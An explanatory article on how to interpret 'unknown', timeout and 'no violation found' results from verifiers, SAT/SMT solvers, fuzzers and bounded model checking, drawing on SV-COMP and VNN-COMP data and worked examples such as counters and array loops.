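# Incomplete search and safety claims: what "no violation found" shows

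## What a search can report and how it can fail

Many claims that a computer system is safe rest on a search for a case in which it fails. Engineers use a solver, a testing tool or a team of attackers to look for such a case. If they find none, the result can be as strong as a mathematical proof or almost worthless as evidence, depending on what the search covered and why it stopped.

Most of the claims at issue are safety properties. Reinhard (2024), in *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, calls a program safe "if something bad never happens". The basic case is memory safety, which means that the program never accesses memory that it has not allocated or has already freed. Such a property applies to every input and every run, so a single violation (an input, a run or, in some searches, a program that breaks the property) refutes it. A search that finds no violation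 proves the property only if it covered every place where a violation could be.

Testing every possible input is practical only for small systems. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Reinhard repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, which is right for programs of that size. But if a program has only ten thousand possible inputs and behaves the same way each time, testing all of them can prove that none triggers a bug. When there are too many inputs to test individually, covering them all requires reasoning about many at once.

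### Six kinds of search

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true/false variables and looks for values that make it true. It returns "sat" when it finds such values and "unsat" when it has proved that none exist. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers do the same for formulas that also contain integers, arrays or machine arithmetic. To check a safety property, an engineer writes a formula that describes a violation. If the solver returns "sat", the values it found describe a specific violation, and if it returns "unsat", the property holds.

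A program synthesiser searches a chosen language for a program that meets a specification. It can fail to find one because the language contains no such program or because the search ran out of time, in which case such a program may still exist.

Neural network verification checks whether a network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated region, for instance whether an image classifier keeps its label when each pixel changes slightly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, whose specifications also describe violations.

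A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and records any crash. *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (Correnson and Steinhöfel, 2023) describes the common kind, which mutates earlier inputs and keeps the mutants that reach new parts of the code. In red-teaming, people or automated attackers try to make a system, often a language model, do something its developer has prohibited. They stop when the budget runs out, and somebody has to judge which outputs count as violations.

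### Three verdicts, and how they can be wrong

Each of these searches can end in a verdict of "holds", "violated" or "unknown". The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) calls these TRUE, FALSE and UNKNOWN. Under SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, the organisers count a crash, a timeout or running out of memory as UNKNOWN, so a tool that hits its time limit has not reported whether the program contains a violation.

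A tool is sound if the property holds whenever the tool returns "holds". It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it would return "holds" whenever the property holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines both terms the same way for neural network verifiers. The table compares each verdict with the truth and shows SV-COMP's points in brackets.

| Verdict | No violation exists | A violation exists |
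|---|---|---|
| "holds" | correct proof (+2) | missed violation (−32): the tool is not sound |
| "violated" | false alarm (−16): the tool is not complete | correct find (+1) |
| "unknown" | no answer (0): the tool is not complete, if more time and memory would never help | no answer (0) |

A missed violation carries the largest penalty, and a search that reports "holds" whenever it finds nothing makes this error repeatedly. In the largest category of the 2026 contest, tools must decide whether a C program can ever reach a marked error function. SV-COMP (2026) lists 11,308 tasks in this category where the property holds and 3,067 where it fails. A tool that found no violations and returned "holds" every time would be right on 79% of these tasks, but its points summed over all tasks would be −75,528, even if the judges accepted all its correct answers. Its official score would be lower still,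 because the contest gives small sub-categories the same weight as large ones.

A tool that always returns "holds" is useless but complete, because it returns "holds" whenever the property holds. Szász and colleagues note that heuristic attacks on neural networks are similar, since a search that reports success when it finds no adversarial input is complete but not sound. Completeness alone therefore gives no reason to believe an empty result. Soundness does, but a tool that always returns "unknown" is also sound, and real tools fail to verify some properties that hold. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) reports tests of Boogie, a program verifier that uses an SMT solver to check its proof obligations. The tests found no incorrect program that Boogie accepted, but Boogie rejected 65,347 of about 331,000 correct programs, roughly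 20%.

A rejection of that kind shows only that there might be a violation. In course slides from the University of Washington, a verifier can output "might be wrong" or "is right", while a linter, a tool that flags suspicious code, can output "is wrong" or "might be right". An alarm without a concrete violation belongs with the "unknowns".

### Two communities, opposite words

Different fields use "sound" and "complete" with their meanings swapped. Reinhard explains that for people who build program verifiers, soundness means that any property the tool proves does hold. People who build model checkers, which explore a system's possible runs, call the same quality completeness, because the search has not missed any bugs.

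In *From Soundiness to Soundness*, Smaragdakis traces the confusion to differences between tools' claims. An analysis is sound if its claim implies the truth. A bug detector's claim is that its warnings are real, and a verifier's is that no bugs remain, so "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". Correnson and Steinhöfel avoid the problem by using separate terms for testing and proof: T-soundness means that every reported bug is real, and P-soundness means that every program the tool passes has a proof of correctness. The meaning of "false positive" also varies. Most people would use it for false alarms, but Kiniry, Morkan and Denby use it for errors that the Java checker ESC/Java2 misses.

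In a safety document, "our tool is sound" may mean only that every bug the tool reports is real, and soundness in that sense doesn't support a report of no bugs. From here on, "sound" and "complete" refer to the verdict "holds", as in the table. The one exception is the term "completeness threshold", which follows the other usage and means a bound large enough that any violation would already appear within it. Reinhard concedes that "soundness threshold" would make more sense for verification but keeps the established name.

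### Complete in principle, unanswered in practice

A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle a question only "given enough time and memory", so in practice it can leave many unsettled. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran five complete verifiers on ordinary processors against 2,500 robustness questions about networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Together the five settled 972 questions, or 39%, and no single question was settled by all five. Three complete verifiers running on graphics processors settled 2,364 questions in the same category. The networks were the same, so most of the unsettled questions in the first run reflected the limits of the algorithms and hardware and were not evidence that the networks were robust or fragile.

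Verifiers for conventional software also leave many tasks unsolved. In *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, Beyer and Strejček (2026) report that UAutomizer, the overall winner on C programs, solved 16,550 of 36,402 tasks, with 15 minutes of processor time for each. On another 736 it gave the right answer, but no independent checker confirmed the supporting record. It raised 7 false alarms and returned 3 wrong proofs. The remaining 19,106 tasks, a little over half, were left without an answer that counted. More time would settle some of them, but memory safety and many other properties are undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for all programs, however long it runs.

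### Why "violated" is easier to check than "holds"

A reported violation comes with an input, and we can check the report by running the program on that input to see whether the violation occurs. It doesn't matter whether the tool found the input by a lucky guess or after a year of computation.

"Holds" is a claim about all inputs, so no single run can show that it is true. A sceptic has to repeat the reasoning or check a certificate, which is a record of the reasoning that a small independent program can go through. Correnson and Steinhöfel note that checking a complex proof is arguably harder than checking whether an input causes a bug. SV-COMP's time limits reflect this difference, giving a checker 90 seconds to confirm a violation and 300 seconds to confirm a proof. For memory safety, the contest has a format for recording violations but none for recording proofs, so a correct "holds"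 earns points without any supporting record.

The neural network contest's scoring relies on the asymmetry. Nobody knows the right answer to most of its questions in advance, so when tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. If its counterexample is valid, the tools that returned "holds" were wrong and lose 150 points each. The rule is sensible, but when every tool wrongly returns "holds", no one produces a counterexample and the error stays in the results.

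Checking a violation can also take more than running it. Computers round their arithmetic, so an input that narrowly violates a property in the verifier's calculation may not violate it when the network runs elsewhere. In 2026 the organisers recomputed each network output in one fixed software environment. If the output met the description of a violation only to within a tolerance of 10^-4, the tool kept its points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's "holds". Violations are also hard to check when a property requires something good to happen eventually. A violation of "this program always stops" is a run that never ends, which nobody can observe in full, so SV-COMP asks for a path into a loop that repeats forever.

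### Three thousand inputs out of ten thousand

Suppose a program accepts exactly 10,000 different inputs, and a tester has tried 3,000 distinct ones and found none bad. The verdict on "no input is bad" is "unknown", since 7,000 inputs remain untested. The tester can say more than that, but what they can say depends on how any bad input would have come to be where it is among the 10,000.

If a single bad input is equally likely to be any of the 10,000, the tests miss it with probability 7,000/10,000, or 70%. If two bad inputs are placed at random, the tests miss both with probability (7,000/10,000) × (6,999/9,999), or about 49%. For ten, the probability of missing them all is about 2.8%. A clean result is therefore decent evidence against a widespread fault but poor evidence against an isolated one. For random tests, statisticians use similar reasoning to calculate an upper confidence bound,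 which is the highest failure rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence level.

The 70% is the chance of a clean result if one bad input exists. It is easy to mistake for the chance that one exists, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Suppose a tester thought the program was equally likely to have one bad input or none. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability they assign to a bad input should fall only from 50% to 0.35/0.85, or about 41%.

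An adversary who has seen the test list can put the bad input among the 7,000 untested inputs, where the tests are certain to miss it. Raising the number of tests to 9,999 does not help, because the adversary needs only one untested input. If, instead of reusing the known list, the tester draws a new random 3,000 after the adversary has placed the bad input, the chance of missing it returns to 70%. Every input then has a 30% chance of being tested.

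Faults can also be hard to find when no adversary has hidden them. Correnson and Steinhöfel describe a program that fails only when one input equals a hash (a scrambled numerical summary) of two others. Random guessing and mutation will almost never produce that combination, so a fuzzer could run for a very long time without finding the fault.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers break the main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on something a reviewer can inspect, such as a proof or a test record. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. In the example above, the test record fully supports the claim that none of the 3,000 tested inputs is bad. To conclude that no input is bad, the writer needs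 another premise, such as that the program handles untested inputs the same way as tested ones. If reviewers discovered that the program's supplier had the test list all along, that would be a defeater for this step.

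## "Unknown" and "timeout" in SAT and SMT solving

If a SAT or SMT solver stops without returning "sat" or "unsat", a violation may or may not exist. The next step depends on why the solver stopped. More time or a faster machine may be enough, but some solvers can never return "unsat", and for some kinds of formula no algorithm gives an answer every time.

### Local search never returns "unsat"

A SAT solver receives its formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives, such as "x or not y", and a solution must make at least one alternative in every clause true. WalkSAT, a widely used local search algorithm, starts from a random guess and repairs it. *Approximate analysis of search algorithms with "physical" methods* describes the simplest version:

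1. Give every variable a random value.
2. If every clause is true, return "satisfiable" and the values.
3. Otherwise, pick a false clause at random, pick one of its variables at random and flip that variable's value. The clause is now true, but others may have become false.
4. Go back to step 2, or return "don't know" if the number of flips has reached a preset limit.

WalkSAT can't return "unsat". Take the clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". Exactly one of them is false whatever the values of x and y. WalkSAT repairs that clause, which makes another one false, and this continues until it reaches its limit and returns "don't know". It returns the same answer when a formula has a solution but the search reaches the limit before finding it.

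Many failed runs together can be evidence that no solution exists. Schöning analysed a random search for solutions to formulas with three alternatives per clause (3-SAT). Each trial starts at random and makes 3N flips, where N is the number of variables. In the worst case the search takes about (4/3)^N steps to find an existing solution, according to *Solving satisfiability problems by fluctuations*, so a single trial succeeds with a probability of roughly (3/4)^N. Reducing the chance of missing a solution to below 1% takes about 4.6 × (4/3)^N trials, which is about 1,450 for 20 variables, 8 million for 50 and 14 trillion for 100. *Relaxation and Metastability in the RandomWalkSAT search procedure* points out that Schöning's bound is true for any instance. It holds even if an adversary chooses the formula, because the randomness comes from the algorithm's own choices.

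Formulas from real programs are far too large for this guarantee, so how much evidence a "don't know" provides depends on the kind of formula. Random formulas almost never have a solution once the ratio of clauses to variables passes a certain threshold. For clauses with two alternatives, *WalkSAT is linear on random 2-SAT* (2024) proves that the expected time WalkSAT takes to find a solution grows only in proportion to the number of variables, all the way up to that threshold. For longer clauses, *Walksat stalls well below the satisfiability threshold* (2016) proves that it can run for exponentially many steps on formulas that do have solutions. A long unsuccessful run is therefore good evidence that a random formula has no solution if its clauses have two alternatives, but poor evidence if they are longer.

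### Clause learning and the pigeonhole formulas

Most SAT solvers in verification tools use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values follow. If these values make a clause false, the solver derives a new clause that rules out the guesses responsible, adds it to the formula and undoes one or more guesses. On the four clauses above, the solver might guess that x is false. Then "x or y" forces y to be true, which makes "x or not y" false, so the solver learns that x must be true. With x true, "not x or y" forces y to be true, which makes "not x or not y" false. No guess is left to undo, so the solver returns "unsat".

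Given enough time, a solver of this kind always returns "sat" or "unsat". *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (2024) notes that CDCL solvers can handle practical problems with millions of variables, and that a run ending in "unsat" can be written as a resolution proof. Each new clause in such a proof combines two earlier ones, one containing a variable and the other its negation. If the shortest resolution proof is astronomically long, the run is too, on any hardware.

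The pigeonhole formulas are the standard example. They encode the impossible task of putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no two in the same hole. Grosof, Zhang and Heule give the usual encoding in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022). It has one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, a clause for each pigeon stating that it is in some hole, and a clause for each hole and pair of pigeons stating that the two are not both in that hole. With ten holes, the encoding has 110 variables and 561 clauses. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of these formulas is exponentially long.

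Grosof and colleagues ran two leading solvers, CaDiCaL and Kissat, on the formulas with a ten-minute limit. The solvers' proofs grew exponentially with n. Short proofs exist if they may introduce new variables. Stephen Cook's idea was to remove one pigeon and one hole, and to move any pigeon in the removed hole to the hole that the removed pigeon had occupied. The new variables describe this smaller arrangement, and the proof repeats the step until the contradiction is obvious. For 100 holes, the version by Grosof and colleagues adds 2,456,527 clauses, only about five times as many as the formula contains.

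A timeout on a pigeonhole formula thus reflects the solver's method of proof and is not a sign of a violation. Engineering properties can have the same structure, such as the requirement that a scheduler never fits eleven jobs into ten slots. Stronger methods of proof have been hard to build into general solvers. *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving* (2017) reports limited practical success with them, and some solvers recognise the pigeonhole pattern only when the formula uses a particular encoding. Other kinds of formula are also hard for resolution. The 2024 paper on parity proves that contradictory formulas built from only two constraints, each fixing whether the number of true variables is odd or even, almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs.

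Even when a short resolution proof exists, the solver has to find it. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) proves that a clause-learning solver with a fixed rule for choosing variables needs only polynomial time to refute formulas that describe a finite ordering with no smallest element. Older solvers that backtrack without learning clauses need exponential time on the same formulas. A formula that times out on one solver can therefore be refuted by another.

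### Undecidable theories and quantifiers

SMT solvers share these limits and have others. The SMT problem is undecidable for formulas over the real numbers that may contain the sine function, so every correct solver fails to answer on some of these formulas.

Statements with quantifiers, such as "for every x, f(x) is greater than x", cause a similar difficulty. A solver can't try every x, so it picks particular values and adds statements such as "f(3) is greater than 3". If the added statements contradict the rest of the formula, "unsat" is correct. If the solver runs out of values its rules allow, it returns "unknown", because a value it never tried might have produced a contradiction. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) calls a solver stable if it returns "unsat" whenever some way to do so exists. In an unstable solver, the order of the steps can decide between "unsat" and "unknown".

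Solvers can also take very different times on logically equivalent versions of the same query, an effect that *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) measures on 60,000 forms of query. An engineer who renames a variable or reorders some lines may therefore get a timeout on a property that the solver proved the day before, even though the program's behaviour is unchanged.

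A solver can stop without an answer before it reaches the time limit. SMT-COMP's *Equality (Unsat Core Track)* (2025) reports results from the annual SMT solver contest on 2,698 formulas with quantifiers, with a limit of 20 minutes each. cvc5 returned "unsat" on all but 26. SMTInterpol left 1,108 unsolved. It timed out on 651 of these and never ran out of memory. It stopped on the other 457 for some other reason, so a longer limit would probably not have helped with them. cvc5 must have proved at least 1,082 of the formulas that SMTInterpol left unsolved to be unsatisfiable. If those formulas had described violations, SMTInterpol would have left at least 1,082 true properties unproved.

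An "unknown" result may come from the verifier rather than the solver it calls. Stainless is a verifier that turns a program and its specification into many small SMT queries. *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (2026) reports that some "unknown" results originate in Stainless itself. Running the solvers directly on the queries left fewer unsolved, and at least one of Z3, cvc5 and Bitwuzla solved almost every query.

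### Solvers that answer a loosened question

For formulas with functions such as sine, some solvers avoid undecidability by answering a slightly different question. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define the δ-weakening of a formula, which allows each numerical condition to be off by a small amount δ. For example, "x = 0" becomes "|x| ≤ δ". A δ-complete solver returns one of two answers:

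- "unsat": the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat": the loosened formula has a solution.

Every solution of the original formula also solves the loosened one, so "unsat" also holds for the original and proves the property. "δ-sat" may mean a real violation or a near miss. Suppose a violation is a tank's water level reaching 10 metres, and the level peaks at 9.9995 metres. With δ = 0.001, the loosened formula requires a level of at least 9.999 metres, which the water reaches. The original formula is false and the loosened one is true, so the solver may return either answer. With δ = 0.0001, the threshold is 9.9999 metres, and the solver must return "unsat". If the level peaked at 10.2 metres, the solver would have to return "δ-sat" for every δ.

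The loosened question is decidable because checking a finite grid of points can answer it. For a single equation f(x) = 0 with x in a bounded interval, the solver chooses a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any x and a nearby grid point, then calculates f at each grid point with an error below δ/8. If some calculated value is below δ/2 in absolute value, the true value there is below 5δ/8 in absolute value, so the loosened equation has a solution. Otherwise, the absolute value of f is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and at least δ/8 everywhere else, so the original equation has no solution. Practical solvers use cleverer methods, but they can also time out, and the problem is still NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and sines.

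How to treat a "δ-sat" result depends on the claim being made. Gao and colleagues argue that if a tiny perturbation would make a system unsafe, "it can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". That is sensible for an engineer deciding whether to raise the tank's wall. It is less convincing as a general rule, because δ applies to the numbers in the formula, and changing those may not correspond to any physical disturbance. For example, multiplying both sides of an equation by 1,000 leaves its solutions unchanged but makes the same δ a thousand times stricter.

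*Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (2014) calls a "δ-sat" result on a formula with no solution a false alarm, and takes it as a sign that the formula is fragile. *LLM2Cert* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes mathematical objects and solvers check the conditions those objects must meet. The system treats "δ-sat" as inconclusive, like a timeout, and passes the unchanged condition to a tool that attempts a full proof. This is the right treatment when the claim is that a property holds, because neither "δ-sat" nor a timeout proves or refutes that claim.

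### What a timeout shows

A timeout proves nothing about the property, but it could still change how likely a violation is. That depends on how often the tool fails to answer when the property holds, compared with when it is violated. The results of SV-COMP 2026 allow a rough calculation for software verifiers, many of which rely on SMT solvers. Beyer and Strejček list right, unconfirmed and wrong answers for the three leading tools, both overall and separately for "holds" and "violated". The table gives what remains of the 36,402 C tasks after subtracting all these answers.

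| Verifier | Tasks without an answer that counted | Share of all tasks | Share of these with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 19,106 | 52.5% | 33.5% |
| CPAchecker | 13,836 | 38.0% | 26.8% |
| Symbiotic | 19,892 | 54.6% | 22.1% |

Of all the tasks, 32.5% contain a violation. Among the tasks UAutomizer left unanswered, the share with a violation was almost the same. Among those Symbiotic left unanswered, it was about ten percentage points lower, because Symbiotic is better at finding violations than at proving their absence. It earned points on 62% of the programs with a violation and on only 36% of those without. A good bug finder's failure to answer is therefore mild evidence that a program is correct, but treating all of Symbiotic's unanswered tasks as safe would have meant accepting 4,402 faulty programs. These percentages depend on the contest's mix of tasks, which may be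 very different from the mix in a company's own code.

Unanswered cases also differ from answered ones, because many properties hold by some margin and proofs tend to get harder as that margin shrinks. If the water in the tank peaked at 9 metres, a coarse calculation would prove that it stays below 10, but a peak of 9.9995 metres would require an accuracy of half a millimetre. Neural network verifiers showed the same pattern in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026), where one-hour timeouts were especially common when a slightly larger input region changed the answer from "unsat" to "sat".

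Leaving timeouts out of a success rate is misleading. Suppose an engineer checks 1,000 properties, and the solver proves 780, finds violations of 20 and times out on 200. Dropping the timeouts gives a success rate of 97.5%. But if the timeouts are borderline cases and half of them are violations, only 88% of the properties hold, and there are 120 violations, six times as many as the solver found. Without knowing how the timeouts divide, the engineer can say only that between 78% and 98% of the properties hold.

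Leaving out timeouts also makes a weaker search look better. Suppose the engineer shortens the time limit, and the solver now times out on 100 of the harder cases it used to answer, 85 with proofs and 15 with violations.

| Time limit | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Rate without timeouts | Proved, out of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 780 | 20 | 200 | 97.5% | 78.0% |
| Shorter | 695 | 5 | 300 | 99.3% | 69.5% |

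The system is unchanged and the engineer knows less about it, yet the first rate has gone up.

Published results use both kinds of rate, over settled cases and over all cases. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) excludes timeouts from its robustness statistics but reports their frequency, which was between 1% and 5% in the main experiments and averaged 8.6% in one set of further tests. Readers can use this to work out the possible range. For example, if 95% of the settled cases had been robust and 8.6% of all cases had timed out, the rate over all cases would lie between 86.8% and 95.4%. *FocusBranch* (2026) gives as its headline figure 2,799 instances verified out of all 3,189 candidates, or 87.8%. Each timeout lowers this rate, so the figure can't improve when the verifier gets worse.

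### When guessing "holds" pays

A contest that gave no penalty for wrong answers would encourage tools to guess instead of returning "unknown". With SV-COMP's scores, a guess of "holds" gains 2 points if it is right and loses 32 if it is wrong. In the neural network contest, VNN-COMP, Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for any correct answer, −150 for any wrong one and, as in SV-COMP, 0 for "unknown". Suppose a tool has no proof, but its developer believes that the property holds with probability p. Guessing "holds" then gains points on average if

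- SV-COMP: 2p − 32(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 32/34, or about 94.1%.
- VNN-COMP: 10p − 150(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 150/160, or about 93.8%.

The other rules change these thresholds. In many SV-COMP categories, a "holds" earns points only if an independent checker confirms the supporting record, so a guess without such a record can lose points but not gain any. In VNN-COMP, the average gain from guessing "holds" is 10 − 160c(1 − p), where p is the probability that the property holds and c is the chance that another tool refutes a wrong "holds" with a valid counterexample. When c is one half, guessing gains points on average if p is above 87.5%. When c is below 1/16, it does so even if the property is certainly false.

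In SV-COMP 2026, a tool could score well by guessing in the category for integer overflow in concurrent programs. According to SV-COMP, the property holds in 660 of the category's 668 tasks. The contest requires no supporting record for a "holds" answer in this category. A program that always returned "holds", without reading its input, would declare all eight faulty programs correct and still earn 2 × 660 − 32 × 8 = 1,064 points. Only two real tools scored higher, iekke with 1,158 and Deagle with 1,150.

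The break-even point is reasonable for ranking research tools, but a safety claim needs far more confidence. At 94.1%, about one guess in 17 is wrong. If a system's safety depends on 100 properties, and each independently has a 94.1% chance of holding, the chance that all hold is about 0.2%. SV-COMP would have to raise its penalty for a wrong proof from 32 points to about 2 million to make guessing worthwhile only when the chance of error is below one in a million.

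## Guarantees that hold up to a bound

A solver that can't prove a system safe forever may still be able to prove that nothing goes wrong in its first 20 steps. Bounded model checking produces proofs of this kind. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a bound k, usually starting at 0.
2. Write a formula with k + 1 copies of the system's variables, one for each moment from 0 to k. The formula requires copy 0 to be a starting state, each later copy to follow from the one before by a legal step, and at least one copy to be a bad state.
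3. Give the formula to a SAT solver. Stop if it returns "sat". If it returns "unsat", raise k and repeat.

With I for "is a starting state", T for "is a legal step" and B for "is bad", the formula is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ)).

An "unsat" here proves that no input can cause a violation within k steps, but a violation at step k + 1 remains possible. The formula grows with k, so the solver eventually times out. In 2003, Biere and colleagues reported that solvers usually couldn't reach bugs more than 80 clock cycles deep in a reasonable time, although one test on a microprocessor went to 144. Solvers have improved a great deal since then, but they still time out at some depth on every system.

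### Two counters

Two counters each store a number from 0 to 7 in three bits and start at 0. The full counter counts up to 7 and then returns to 0. The short counter returns to 0 after 4. The safety property is that the counter never shows 6.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | **6** | 7 |
| Short counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

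A check to depth 5 returns "unsat" for both counters, but the full counter fails one step later. The short counter never fails. It is back at 0 by step 5, so the check covered every value it can reach.

For the short counter, 5 is therefore a completeness threshold. For any property that forbids certain states, one such threshold is the length of the shortest route to the farthest reachable state, which is 7 for the full counter and 4 for the short one. A depth of 6 would be enough to catch the full counter's violation, but we know this only because we know where the violation is, and a useful threshold has to be found without that knowledge.

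Calculating the number of steps exactly is hard for a plain SAT solver, because it must show that every long route has a shorter alternative. Engineers can instead use an upper estimate, the length of the longest loop-free path, which is a run from a starting state that never visits the same state twice. A shortest route never repeats a state, so it can't be longer than this. The solver looks for a loop-free run of k steps and raises k until there is none. For the short counter, it finds one with 4 steps but none with 5, so the depth-5 check is a full proof. For the full counter, it finds one with 7 steps, so a check to depth 5 isn't enough.

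The estimate can be far too high. Suppose the full counter also has an input that loads any chosen value. Every value is then one step from the start, so the threshold is 1. But the counter can still go through all eight values in order, so the longest loop-free path is still 7 steps. With 32 bits, the threshold is still 1 and the estimate is 4,294,967,295. *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (2020) notes that finding the longest loop-free path is NP-hard even when every state is listed explicitly. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) concludes that there is no practical way to compute this path's length or bound it tightly.

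Some systems have small thresholds. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports that for synchronous distributed algorithms, in which computers proceed in lockstep, the bounds were between 1 and 8. Engineers can also derive a threshold from a system's design. Biere and colleagues describe a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers over several clock cycles. Checking output bit i, counting from 0, requires i + 1 cycles, so no check had to go beyond 16 cycles. The solver proved each of the 16 bits correct in under four minutes.

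A bounded proof is also enough if the system can never run past the bound. If separate hardware reset the full counter after every five steps, the counter would never show 6. The safety claim would then depend on the reset as well as the proof, and a reviewer would have to check both.

### Removing the bound with k-induction

Ordinary induction proves that a property holds at the start and that each good state leads only to good states. The second part often fails for a property that is true, because some good state that the system never reaches would lead to a bad one. k-induction makes the proof easier by assuming k good states in a row. It consists of two checks:

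- **Base case:** the first k states of every run are good.
- **Inductive step:** after any k consecutive good states, the next state is good. The run may begin in any state, including one that the system never reaches.

If the base case and the inductive step both hold, the property holds forever. Suppose the short counter's circuit goes from 4 to 0 and otherwise adds 1, with 7 wrapping round to 0. Its three bits can represent 5, but the counter never reaches it. With k = 1, the inductive step fails because 5 is a good state that leads to 6. With k = 2, a violation would need a good state before the 5, but no value leads to 5, so the inductive step holds. The base case also holds because the first two values are 0 and 1. Two states are therefore enough to prove that the short counter never shows 6, fewer than the depth-5 check examined.

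For the full counter, the inductive step fails at every k up to 6, because runs such as 4, 5, 6 are possible. At k = 7, the base case covers the values from 0 to 6 and finds the violation.

The inductive step can also fail at every k even when the property is true. If the short counter is changed so that from the unreachable value 5 it can either stay at 5 or move to 6, the run 5, 5, 5, …, 6 can contain any number of good states before the bad one. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, solve this by requiring all the states in the run to be different. K-induction then eventually succeeds on every safe system with finitely many states. But the k it needs may be huge, and the number of extra conditions grows with the square of k, reaching about half a million for a run of 1,000 steps. Most of the examples they tried needed only a small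 k.

Another remedy is to prove a stronger property. "The counter never exceeds 4" implies that the counter never shows 6, and ordinary induction proves it even for the modified counter, because 4 leads to 0 and any smaller value leads to a value of at most 4. For real systems, finding a stronger property that works is often the difficult part. If nobody finds one and k-induction runs out of time, the verdict is "unknown", but the base cases already checked remain valid as bounded guarantees.

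### A few array sizes that settle all sizes

Programs can accept inputs of any size, so a bounded check usually limits input size as well as the number of steps. A program that handles arrays of every length has infinitely many states, and its longest loop-free path may also be infinite. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs*, therefore look for thresholds in input size.

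One example is a loop over an array of size s, whose valid positions run from 0 to s − 1. The loop reads position i + 2 for each i from 0 to s − 2. For sizes 0 and 1 the loop never runs, so a check of those sizes finds nothing wrong. At size 2 it runs once, with i = 0, and reads position 2, which is outside the array. It also reads outside every larger array.

In the general version, i runs from L to s − R and the loop reads position i + Z, where L, R and Z are fixed numbers. The loop runs at least once if s is at least L + R. The lowest position it reads is L + Z, which is outside the array if L + Z is negative. The highest is s − R + Z, which is outside if it is at least s, and this simplifies to Z ≥ R. Neither condition contains s, so sizes of at least L + R are either all safe or all unsafe, and checking any one of them is enough. In the example, L is 0 and R is 2, so it is enough to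 check size 2.

*Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023), by the same three researchers, applies the idea to a program containing a bubble sort. Here too, checking arrays of size 2 covers all sizes. The researchers note that if the program also processes a list, the guarantee is still bounded by the length of that list. But an engineer who no longer has to check ten array sizes can use the time to check longer lists, perhaps up to 15 elements instead of 10. The engineer can then claim that the program is safe for arrays of any size and lists of up to 15 elements.

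The researchers derived these thresholds by hand, and the thresholds apply only to simple loops that neither allocate nor free memory. Sotoudeh (2025), in *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C*, automates a related argument with a tool called Shrinker, which tries to prove that if a program crashes on some input, it also crashes on a smaller one. Inputs can't keep getting smaller forever, so a program with this property never crashes. For example, a program might set every element of an array to zero and then crash if it finds one that isn't zero. If it crashed at some element after the first, it would also crash on the shorter array left by deleting the first element. Shrinker verified 58 string-processing problems drawn from projects such as Linux and Git, while the next best tool verified 20.

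### Do most bugs show up in small cases?

Without a threshold, engineers often defend a small bound by arguing that most bugs show up in some small case, an idea known as the small scope hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible for mistakes such as reading one position too far, which tend to cause a failure within one or two iterations of a loop.

In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) put 89 known memory safety defects back into four operating systems for embedded devices and checked the affected code with a bounded model checker. They first limited each loop to one pass, then raised the limit where some lines of code would otherwise never have run. These small bounds exposed 66 of the defects (74%), and higher bounds exposed another 8. The other 15 went undetected, including 10 on which the checker ran out of memory. Small bounds were enough for 89% of the 74 defects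 that the checker found at any bound.

That is good support for using small bounds to look for bugs, but weaker support for claiming that no bugs remain, since the original checks missed about a quarter of the defects. The sample may also favour the hypothesis. All 89 defects came from a public database, so somebody had already found them, and the database is less likely to include defects that need a very large input.

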